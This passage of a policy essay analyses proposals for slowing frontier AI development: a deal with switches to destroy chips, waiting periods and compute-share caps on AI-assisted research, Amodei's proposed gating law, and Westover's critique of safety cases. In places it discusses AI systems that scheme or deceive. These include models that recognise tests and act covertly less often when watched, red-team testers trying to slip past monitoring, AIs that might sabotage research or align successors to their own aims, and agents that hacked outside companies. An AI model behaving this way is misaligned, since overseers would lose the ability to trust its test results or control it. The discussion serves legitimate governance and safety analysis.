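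Kokotajlo described this to Lawfare as a fail-safe rather than a strict requirement. He thinks frightened governments might bomb each other's data centers anyway, and that a prepared method is less likely to start a world war. This is a good argument for having the switches, but it does not show that anyone would use them in time.

Davidson doubts that they would. By his figures, inspectors would have to notice cheating and their government would have to act within about two weeks in 2033, and within hours by 2040. A cheating country might also disable its switches beforehand, or copy its best models elsewhere before the data centers were destroyed. With more than two powers, each would depend on others. For example, if some of Europe's data centers were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

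His greatest worry is that a government able to destroy the chips would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from striking first, but under Plan A a country that discovered cheating would have to strike, knowing that it would lose its own data centers in return. That country might also end up weaker. Under the deal, the United States would have less than twice as much computing power as China. Counting only the pre-deal chips that both countries keep in safe storage, the United States would have ten times as much. If the United States cheated, China could punish it only by giving up most of its relative gains.

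Chip factories and robots could quickly replace destroyed data centers, so the plan also exposes them to the rival's strikes. By the late 2030s, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. A president who had inherited the deal and was unsure whether the other side had cheated would be under enormous pressure to wait for better evidence before striking. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the strikes without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

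Destroying the compute would not fully restore the world of 2029 either, because the published algorithms would remain, and so would any stolen copies of top-expert models. Fewer chips would slow the next race, but its participants would start much closer to superintelligence. AI 2040 treats the buildup of data centers as justified only if hidden projects are a serious threat and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. Reliable destruction looks like the least secure of these conditions, because governments would have to carry out a threat that would be ruinous for them.

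Davidson proposes freezing the supply of chips first and letting software advance slowly. The agreement would create less of an overhang, and the world could still add computing power later if unreadable reasoning proved too dangerous. Switching the other way, from adding chips to advancing software, would mean scrapping data centers that had become very valuable. The disadvantages of his proposal are that algorithms leak more easily than chips, and that the safest kind of AI might be less capable at the start. He is unsure which approach is safer, leans toward starting with software, and remains sympathetic to Plan A. His argument about keeping options open is persuasive for the first few years, when nobody would yet know how well verification works.

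### The authors' own odds

The authors think their plan is unlikely to happen. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance between 3% and 15%, and all five considered a race at nearly full speed the most likely path, at 25% to 50%. Kokotajlo has since become a little more hopeful. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of adoption of 5% to 20% from their interview in late July. A week later, Lawfare's interviewer put Kokotajlo's estimate at 18%, up from 15% before OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies, and said his odds of a race had fallen from 30% to 20%.

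The authors expect considerable danger even if governments adopt Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox give roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan. Hamamoto reports that the individual authors put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 70% to 81%, which leaves a risk of 19% to 30%. The figures may differ because they cover different outcomes.

Eli Lifland, who wrote the group's comparison of plans, estimated a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A and a 25% chance under the race. He gave Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future. He is not confident in the exact numbers, only that Plan A is substantially better than the race and the other plans without a deal with China. His comparison assumes that governments seriously attempt each plan from early 2029, so it leaves out the risk that they spend the remaining years negotiating and never reach a deal.

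In *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the plan's release, the plan's lead author, Larsen (2026), admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home might come first and make a deal easier to reach. The group has since proposed limits for American companies, but Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, still treat these as a way to gain about a year to set up a more durable regime, such as Plan A or Plan S.

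## Waiting periods and compute shares: limits on the AI used to do AI research

The limits that the AI Futures Project has proposed for American companies since August 2026 apply to AI research, as does one that Amodei proposed in November. A waiting period stops a company from using a newly trained model for AI research until a set time has passed. A compute share limits the fraction of its computing that a company may use to make models more capable.

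Waiting periods and limits on compute shares are both meant to slow recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, models would build their successors without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A law has to set a limit somewhere between these. A waiting period does this by restricting which models may do the research, whatever the task.

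### A ceiling that trails the frontier

Let M(t) be the level of the most capable model a company has trained by day t. Under a waiting period of N days, the company may use models for AI research on day t only up to the level M(t − N), which is the level of its most capable model N days earlier. This ceiling rises without anyone's approval N days after the company trains a more capable model.

A waiting period is a scheduled ceiling, although the schedule sets only the lag and not the capability levels. It requires no forecast, whereas the Commerce Department had to forecast how fast the largest clusters would grow to keep foreign operators about 12 months behind. A waiting period also doesn't limit the models that a company may build.

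Suppose a company finishes five models in 2027. Each improves on the last by the same amount, and the gaps between them shrink from 120 days to 15.

| Model | Training ends | May do AI research after a 14-day wait | After a 60-day wait | After a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 1 | January 15 | March 2 | April 1 |
| B | May 1 | May 15 | June 30 | July 30 |
| C | June 30 | July 14 | August 29 | September 28 |
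| D | July 30 | August 13 | September 28 | October 28 |
| E | August 14 | August 28 | October 13 | November 12 |

With a 60-day wait, the company's researchers would be using model A in early May while one better model waited. In mid-August they would be using model B while three better models waited, so the same 60-day lag would put them three steps of capability behind instead of one.

In practice the later dates would also slip, because researchers working with weaker models would take longer to produce C, D and E. To estimate the slowdown, suppose research speed is proportional to the level of the models doing the research, and the frontier would double every T₀ days without a wait. With a wait of N days, the frontier eventually doubles every T days instead. The models in use are then below the frontier by a factor of 2^(N/T), which slows research by the same factor, so T = T₀ × 2^(N/T).

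| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99 days | 125 days | 140 days |
| 10 days | 17 days | 34 days | 43 days |

A 60-day wait slows the moderate process by a factor of 1.4 and the very fast one by a factor of 3.4. This formula leaves out human researchers and growing computing power, which both still contribute during a wait, so it suggests that a wait slows faster processes more, but not by how much. That pattern fits Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

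### From 14 days to nine months

Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. If the agency lengthened it from 60 to 90 days, companies would have to stop using models between those ages for this work or, if they could keep using them, would be unable to start using new ones for about a month. The agency could therefore briefly stop the ceiling from rising without defining a capability level.

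Anthropic will wait a much shorter time, 14 days, before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Investors seem not to have minded, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which also included the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model.

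In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier to do AI research. They argue that this would slow progress and also delay the point at which the AIs doing the research could sabotage it, or align the next model with their own aims instead of their developers'.

A wait also gives people time to test a model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait that starts at 10 days and possibly rises to 90, because more capable models may have problems that short tests miss, such as those involving memory or many agents working together. This rule is broader than Amodei's because it blocks all use inside the company except safety testing.

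In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) goes further and proposes requiring companies to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. Patel argues that this would help developers find and fix alignment problems. Millions of users would probably find faults that a company's own testers miss. But a public release also gives the model to rival companies, whose researchers could use it immediately unless the rule covered them too.

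### How much time a wait would buy

The available estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland used it to estimate the delay in reaching a superhuman AI researcher that can fully automate AI research, and in reaching AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) used it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay in reaching superintelligence.

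| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The later milestones are delayed by more than the length of the wait because a model that starts its research late also makes its successor late. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is still modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

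Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time. In their results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days delays superintelligence by about two days for each extra day of waiting. If that held for longer waits, companies would need to wait about six months to delay it by a year. This favors a waiting period closer to the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested.

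All these figures are uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and he calls their assumptions generous. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait applies to every incremental improvement in a model and starts in January 2027, though Amodei's law is still only an outline. The 14-day figures depend on Anthropic's experiment continuing while AI takes over more of the research.

The forecasts also depend heavily on how well AI will learn to judge which research matters. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a gain on a test will be valuable in practice. This change moves the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay of 20 months, which is several times longer than any in the table. If progress is slower to begin with, a wait of a given length should also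 have a smaller proportional effect.

### What counts as a new model

Companies improve their models in many small steps and save versions, called checkpoints, throughout training. A rule that applies only to significantly better models gives companies a reason to release many slightly better ones instead. If a 10-point gain on some test counts as significant, a company whose model scores 100 could release models that score 104, 108 and then 112 without any single step being significant.

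annawang would compare each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait. In this example, the model at 112 would have to wait because it is 12 points above the reference model at 100. Once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the reference, its whole model family is covered. A developer who wrongly claimed that a model was exempt would pay a penalty, and a minimum capability level would keep the rule from applying to many harmless models.

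The waiting period would begin when the developer sends an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. If the developer then changed the weights, the hash would no longer match. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

These rules would prevent the simplest evasions, but a company could still immediately use models just below the threshold for significance, so the real lag would be shorter than the one in Lifland's estimate. annawang would also let a model continue training during the wait, since stopping it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints and would let better algorithms accumulate unused. A company could therefore make large gains within one long training run, even if the model generated much of its own practice material.

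A company might also comply on the computers auditors can see while using its newest model on others. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that such evasion threatens nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips. Enforcing even a rule that isn't about computing therefore requires someone to check what a company's chips are doing.

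### Verified disclosure of computing

Larsen and Dean describe how such checks could work. A company would log every job on its chips, including its chip-hours, who started it and, depending on the type of job, which model, code or data it used. If an AI agent started other jobs, the log would link those jobs to the agent. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use both AI and people to classify each job. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then verify them.

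The report would include an estimated error rate and describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research. The projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. If 10% of the computing in that category were really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would miss all of it about 4% of the time. If the share were 2%, the sample would miss all of it more than half the time. Even if the sample included a disguised project, a reader would have to recognize it from the description.

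Larsen and Dean suggest adding these reports first to the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later to financial disclosures, where a false statement could lead to real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves. They still see a risk of deception by executives, or of a conspiracy hidden from a company's leaders.

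They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit has strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than it reported.

### A cap on the share for capabilities research

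Once auditors can verify these figures, a government could limit one of them. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with hypothetical allocations.

| Use of computing | Without a limit | With a limit of about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
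| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of compute that advances capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, counting the customer use that feeds into training. In the AI Futures Project's post on the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

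The estimate is plausible. Cutting its share from 66% to 15% would leave capabilities research with 4.4 times less compute. If an intelligence explosion runs about six times slower with a tenth of the compute, this cut would make it about 3.2 times slower. If it runs only three times slower, Kokotajlo's lower figure, the cut would make it about twice as slow. An explosion that would have taken a year would instead take roughly two to three years.

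*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives another argument for limiting research compute. It uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes the work of AIs. Doubling labor alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55), while doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast.

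Tadepalli reasons that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing to test their ideas. By this reasoning, AI itself would account for less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up, rather than the 80% METR estimated. METR's assessment suggested that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but research computing also includes experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a waiting period does not limit an important cause of the acceleration, the extra research computing. However, the argument relies partly on Anthropic's incentives, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of how the company divided its chips.

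### What counts as capabilities work

Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define capabilities research precisely. They would include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The main examples are training better models, generating or filtering data, running experiments to improve algorithms, and using AI inside the company to help with any of these.

Many projects have mixed effects. For instance, a method that makes a model cheaper to run for customers also makes the company's own research agents cheaper. Larsen and Dean reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as the work outside it cannot greatly improve capabilities. This is reasonable for a rule with a wide boundary, but the cap would then also restrict some useful safety research.

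They worry about misclassification and about research done on outside computing that never enters the company's records. They would require each company to state explicitly that it does neither. This statement would not detect cheating, but it would make it harder for the company to excuse a misleading report as a disagreement over definitions.

### Shares that respond to measured capability

In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid this classification. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would have to publish the code and outputs of their safety research, with limited exceptions, and auditors would check compliance.

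Publication discourages a company from labeling capabilities research as safety research, because competitors could copy the results. It also makes flagrant violations easy to notice. But if safety research produces a better training method, publishing it could speed up every developer, including those in countries with no limit.

The government would measure the capability of frontier models and adjust the required shares. Suppose it wanted a combined benchmark score to rise by no more than 10 points a year, and the score rose by 15. It could raise the minimum share for customers from 70% to 72%, leaving 3% for other work instead of 5%. If progress were slower than intended, it could lower the minimum.

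This would correct for better algorithms, but regulators would again face the difficulty of measuring equal gains in capability. Still, they could adjust the shares with a much rougher measure than they would need to enforce a precise speed limit. The correction would always come late, because a test can detect a gain only after a company has made it.

### A fixed percentage of a growing total

A percentage cap lets research computing rise whenever a company's total computing rises. ronbodkin's model, like the AI Futures Project's, assumes that computing grows about 2.8-fold a year. If a company starts with 100 units of computing, a 15% cap allows 15 units for research at first and about 42 a year later.

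| Year | Total computing | Capabilities research at 66% | Capabilities research at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66 | 15 |
| 1 | 280 | 185 | 42 |
| 2 | 784 | 517 | 118 |

After about 17 months, capabilities research would have as much computing as before the cap. That would still be 4.4 times less than without the cap, but its computing would grow just as quickly. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. A constant percentage cap does not change the growth rate after the initial cut, so in such a model it would set progress back and then let it return to its earlier pace. However, the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which the cap is mainly meant to slow down.

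A company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips. Under a 15% cap, it would have to put almost six chips to other uses for every chip it added to capabilities research. Revenue from customers would pay for some of these other chips, but they would remain available for research if the cap ended. The company could then increase its research computing more than fourfold without buying anything. This would be a smaller version of the overhang that Davidson fears under Plan A.

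felipecalerof proposes a limit that does not grow with the company. It combines a hard cap on the total amount of research computing with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and limits single training runs as a precaution against evasion. felipecalerof also suggests letting caps rise over time at a rate that regulators can change as they learn more. This gives the government direct control over growth, but someone has to choose the numbers. A percentage is easier to agree on because it needs no forecast, and it requires the same division of computing from every company. It also favors companies that already have the most chips.

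### Choosing between the two limits

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors compute caps, but the comparison is close enough that political feasibility could decide it. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag brings more benefit in the long term, so the post prefers to combine them. It also considers a freeze, which would bar any model above a fixed capability level from doing AI research. A freeze is an ordinary level cap, so unlike the limit set by a waiting period, it would not rise with time.

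Researchers also disagree about where the compute for safety research should come from. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers receive 32 of the 46 percentage points of compute taken from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, instead models a temporary transfer from customers to safety research. In Gan's model, if full-speed development would have a 75% chance of catastrophe, the transfer lowers it to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested also cuts capabilities research, but it lowers these risks by at most one more percentage point.

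This suggests that more safety research could do much of what a slowdown is meant to do. But Gan's regulator must meet a deadline for every capability milestone, which limits how much a slowdown could help. Gan also finds that committing to constant shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside, unless that research also advances capability. So the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research affects both enforcement and whether fixed shares are a good policy.

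Amodei supports speed limits but opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The first argument would also count against a severe compute cap, because American companies could lose their lead. Lifland and colleagues respond that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal.

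According to Lifland, Amodei sees more promise in blocking the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. A compute cap slows all capabilities research equally, however safe the resulting models would be. Lifland still prefers the cap because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough is much harder than measuring how a company uses its chips.

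## Power to block unsafe models: Amodei's proposed law and its critics

Instead of a compute cap, Amodei prefers a law that would let the government halt the training or release of particular models. It would resemble companies' own safety frameworks, except that someone outside the company would judge the evidence.

### From blocking releases to blocking training

Amodei's position became stricter during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. It proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

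By September he also wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. According to Parekh, he floated either limiting the computing that companies spend on capabilities research or blocking models that pass capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. In November he chose the second.

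The November outline has five parts, including the waiting period before new models may do AI research. The other four together work as a gate:

- A company would assess the risks of each frontier model when it starts training the model and again when it starts using it internally.
- A government agency, or private organizations that the government licenses, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks.
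- Outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, much as bank examiners do, and check that its safety practices work as described.
- A qualified agency could block models that, in the words that Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, quotes, "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

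Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to see whether a thief could steal a model's weights. The agency would have the company's own assessment, the outside test results, the security tests and the evaluators' reports. Parekh calls this arrangement close to a license to train, since the agency could stop a training run even without imminent danger.

Amodei describes his proposal as an early outline, and the hardest term to define is "corresponding". Rough scales for capability exist, such as benchmark scores, but nobody has a scale that shows how much a company's safeguards must improve when its model gains ten points. The agency would have to use its judgment or list the required safeguards for each threshold, as Anthropic did in its first policy.

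### Who has to prove what

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, gave the government much less power. It required the danger to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

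| | June essay | Leaked draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Release | Release or use | Release or training |
| Grounds for blocking | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | More than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people | Capability past a threshold without matching safety and security |
| Who decides | The government, in light of outside tests | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A qualified agency, under a defined process |

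Under the draft, an evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that the department would then have to convince a judge in Washington to block the model, and that no other federal agency could suspend it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

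This arrangement is barely a ceiling, because under the leaked draft a developer could release a model unless the government proved it dangerous. Unclear evidence would therefore favor release. The computer export rules had a similar weakness, since a poor security assessment did not stop the limits from rising.

The evaluators' independence was also in doubt. A company could choose and pay its evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators. But Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than that bill on company security, containment failures and automated research.

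Anthropic had a reason for wanting a court involved. An agency that can stop a training run can ruin a company, and officials could use that power against a firm they dislike. Amodei asked in June for protection against political favoritism, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that the executive branch had already targeted. The worry is legitimate, but addressing it does not require putting the burden of proof on the government. A law could make the developer prove its case to an agency, require the agency to publish its reasons, and allow an appeal to a court. This would be compatible with the defined administrative process in the November outline, which Amodei wants in order to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

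After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's preemption language, which would have overridden some state AI laws. The November essay argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who doubts much of Amodei's strategy, strongly agrees with both points.

Congress has passed no such law. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to include the power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies in a draft bill that would also override state laws. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January and are more interested in regulation. President Trump has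 dismissed calls for regulation, and any bill would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### What a safety case can establish

Whoever decides will need a way to organize the evidence, and the usual proposal is a safety case. It begins with a claim specific enough to check, for example that customers' use of a certain model over the next six months will not cause a catastrophe. The developer divides this into smaller claims and supports each with an argument and evidence, which lets a reviewer challenge the weakest part.

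*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments by what they rely on. The developer may argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that the model would not cause one even if it could. For more advanced systems, the developer might also rely on the advice of other AIs that people have good reason to trust.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities works well for weak models. It is fairly convincing if skilled testers try hard to get help with a biological weapon and the model fails at several necessary steps. But developers can no longer make this argument once models improve enough, as Anthropic found with its biology tests in 2025.

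Arguments from control last longer. Testers can play the part of a hostile AI, try to get past the monitoring, and measure how often they succeed. A reviewer can learn from this what an attacker as skilled as the testers could do, but little about a much better attacker. For this reason, AI 2040 stops relying on control once AI reaches about the level of top human experts.

Beyond that level, the case has to show that the model itself is trustworthy, and behavioral tests provide limited evidence of this. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. At a million uses a day, that would still allow about 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

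That assumption is doubtful, because models can often recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

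There is evidence that models act differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and experiments that varied this belief showed that models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore vanish in ordinary use. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at spotting tests.

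An agency could ask for evidence that is harder for a model to influence. Testers can use tasks copied from real work, and researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Amodei wants the embedded evaluators to help assess how a company trains its models, not only the finished products. If an evaluator finds that training rewarded a model for deceiving its graders, that remains a concern however well the model does on tests. But this evidence is much better for finding faults than for proving that none remain.

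### Westover's objection: too late and too narrow

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published a post against the general approach, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Westover describes a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns.

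Westover first supposes that auditors had a magic box that always predicted correctly whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. Even then, he argues, blocking only the dangerous releases would be a bad way to set the pace. He compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is may still go over if the brakes are weaker than expected.

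Fast progress makes this worse. Suppose auditors need 60 days to reach a verdict and the company keeps working in the meantime. When the verdict arrives, the company's capability level will be 1.6 times that of the audited model if it doubles every 90 days, and 64 times if it doubles every 10 days.

The best reply is to assess models earlier. Amodei's law would require a risk assessment at the start of training, and the agency could set its thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous. This answers the objection to gates at release but does not fully answer the point about brakes, because choosing a margin requires a forecast of how fast capability will grow, and Anthropic gave up its sixfold margin because it lacked such a forecast.

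Westover also thinks that a promise to stop later does little for cooperation between companies or countries, because rivals have little reason to believe it. A company that makes a real sacrifice now shows that it is serious. A pause triggered by a failed test could also surprise governments and leave them too little time to negotiate. These are good arguments against relying on conditional rules alone. But a conditional rule can win support from people who would reject an immediate slowdown, because they need only agree that a dangerous model should wait. Which effect is larger depends on politics, and nobody has measured it.

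His second complaint is that the magic box doesn't address theft. A company that gets close to building a dangerous model has probably worked out most of the methods needed, and a thief could use them even if the company never builds the model. Westover points to recent security failures at AI companies, including Anthropic. Methods are also harder to protect than a model's weights, because the weights are a very large file that guards can try to keep in the building, while a researcher can carry an important idea out in their head.

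This objection applies less to Amodei's version because it covers security as well as safety, and auditors would test a company's defenses with simulated attacks. But Deutscher describes those attacks as tests of how well companies protect their weights. To address Westover's point, the law would also need to cover research code, training data and experimental results.

Better security also takes time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay in training Anthropic's next model helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a company often has much to fix before a gate would require it to stop. Westover concedes that poor security alone does not prove that companies should pause today. They might do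 better to continue until AI can help secure their systems, and then pause.

If a bad result can stop development, companies also have less reason to release models widely or to run them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking tests. The public would then know less about the most capable models and might feel safer than it should. Mandatory outside testing would remove part of the incentive to avoid bad results, and the rules on internal models would stop a company from avoiding scrutiny by keeping a model internal, but neither would make companies eager to look for problems themselves.

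### Approval under pressure, and the opposite mistake

Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Safety cases will therefore be complicated, and reviewers will have to rely on judgment without clear principles to guide it. He expects that they will rarely find strong positive evidence of danger, even when the danger is high, and that companies and governments will press them to let progress continue. The likely result is that companies will carry on as before, but with the reviewers' approval. Reviewers might also favor some companies for reasons unrelated to safety, since there is no clear standard to apply.

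If the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, a reviewer who sees no convincing case for safety should refuse the model, even without evidence of danger. This is why the choice in the leaked draft mattered so much. But Westover's prediction is about what reviewers will do, and it takes unusual independence to refuse a model that has done nothing visibly wrong when refusal costs billions of dollars.

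The record so far partly supports him. When Anthropic first had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed the standard that same month. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults its own tests found, and METR, an independent reviewer, publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the research threshold. The harder case, in which a very capable model passes its tests and reviewers must decide whether to trust the results, has hardly come up.

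Westover lists excessive caution as a more minor issue. Reviewers might halt progress for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first, and people would wait longer for its benefits. Weak tests lead reviewers both to approve dangerous models, as he fears, and to block safe ones, and only better evidence would reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. A lenient reviewer stops 6 of them, along with 27 of the 90 safe ones. A stricter reviewer using the same evidence stops 9 of the dangerous models but also 63 of the safe ones.

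The harm from a long halt also depends on how close the competition is. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months and thinks it is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. If so, American companies could stay ahead despite some mistaken delays, but not through an open-ended halt while China continued.

For now, Westover would prefer a limit that doesn't require assessing any model. It could bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or any model made after January 2026. Alternatively, it could cut the computing they use for that research to 10% of the level at the end of 2026, or to zero. Meanwhile, the companies would improve their security and alignment, and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. Westover then wants an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely,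 or perhaps Plan A. If that failed, he would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain time.

Amodei prefers gates mainly because they reward safety. A company that makes its model twice as safe gains nothing under a compute cap, but under a gate it may move to the next level sooner. He also thinks time spent with current models is valuable because they can deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying. In 2023, he writes, studying alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This argument supports slowing down at today's level as much as it supports gates. Amodei opposes a full stop, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

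The incentive is real only if reviewers can tell a safer model from one that merely looks safer. Otherwise a gate rewards companies for persuasive documents and for models that behave well when they detect a test. Westover's proposal to start with simple limits and give safety cases more weight as the methods improve therefore seems better for the next year or two. The two positions differ less in practice than Westover's title suggests. Amodei's law also includes a waiting period, and Westover wants governments to consider each model's risk when they choose a pace. The length of the wait would still matter a great deal, since Westover's six months is at least twice what Amodei suggests as a start.

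### A limit of 1% a month

A government could also limit risk directly. In their August proposals for American regulation, Lifland and colleagues describe a maximum level of risk that the government would enforce, with independent assessors estimating how much risk companies incur. For example, companies might have to keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, below 1% a month. The ceiling on capability would rise whenever a company found a way to build more capable AI without exceeding the risk limit.

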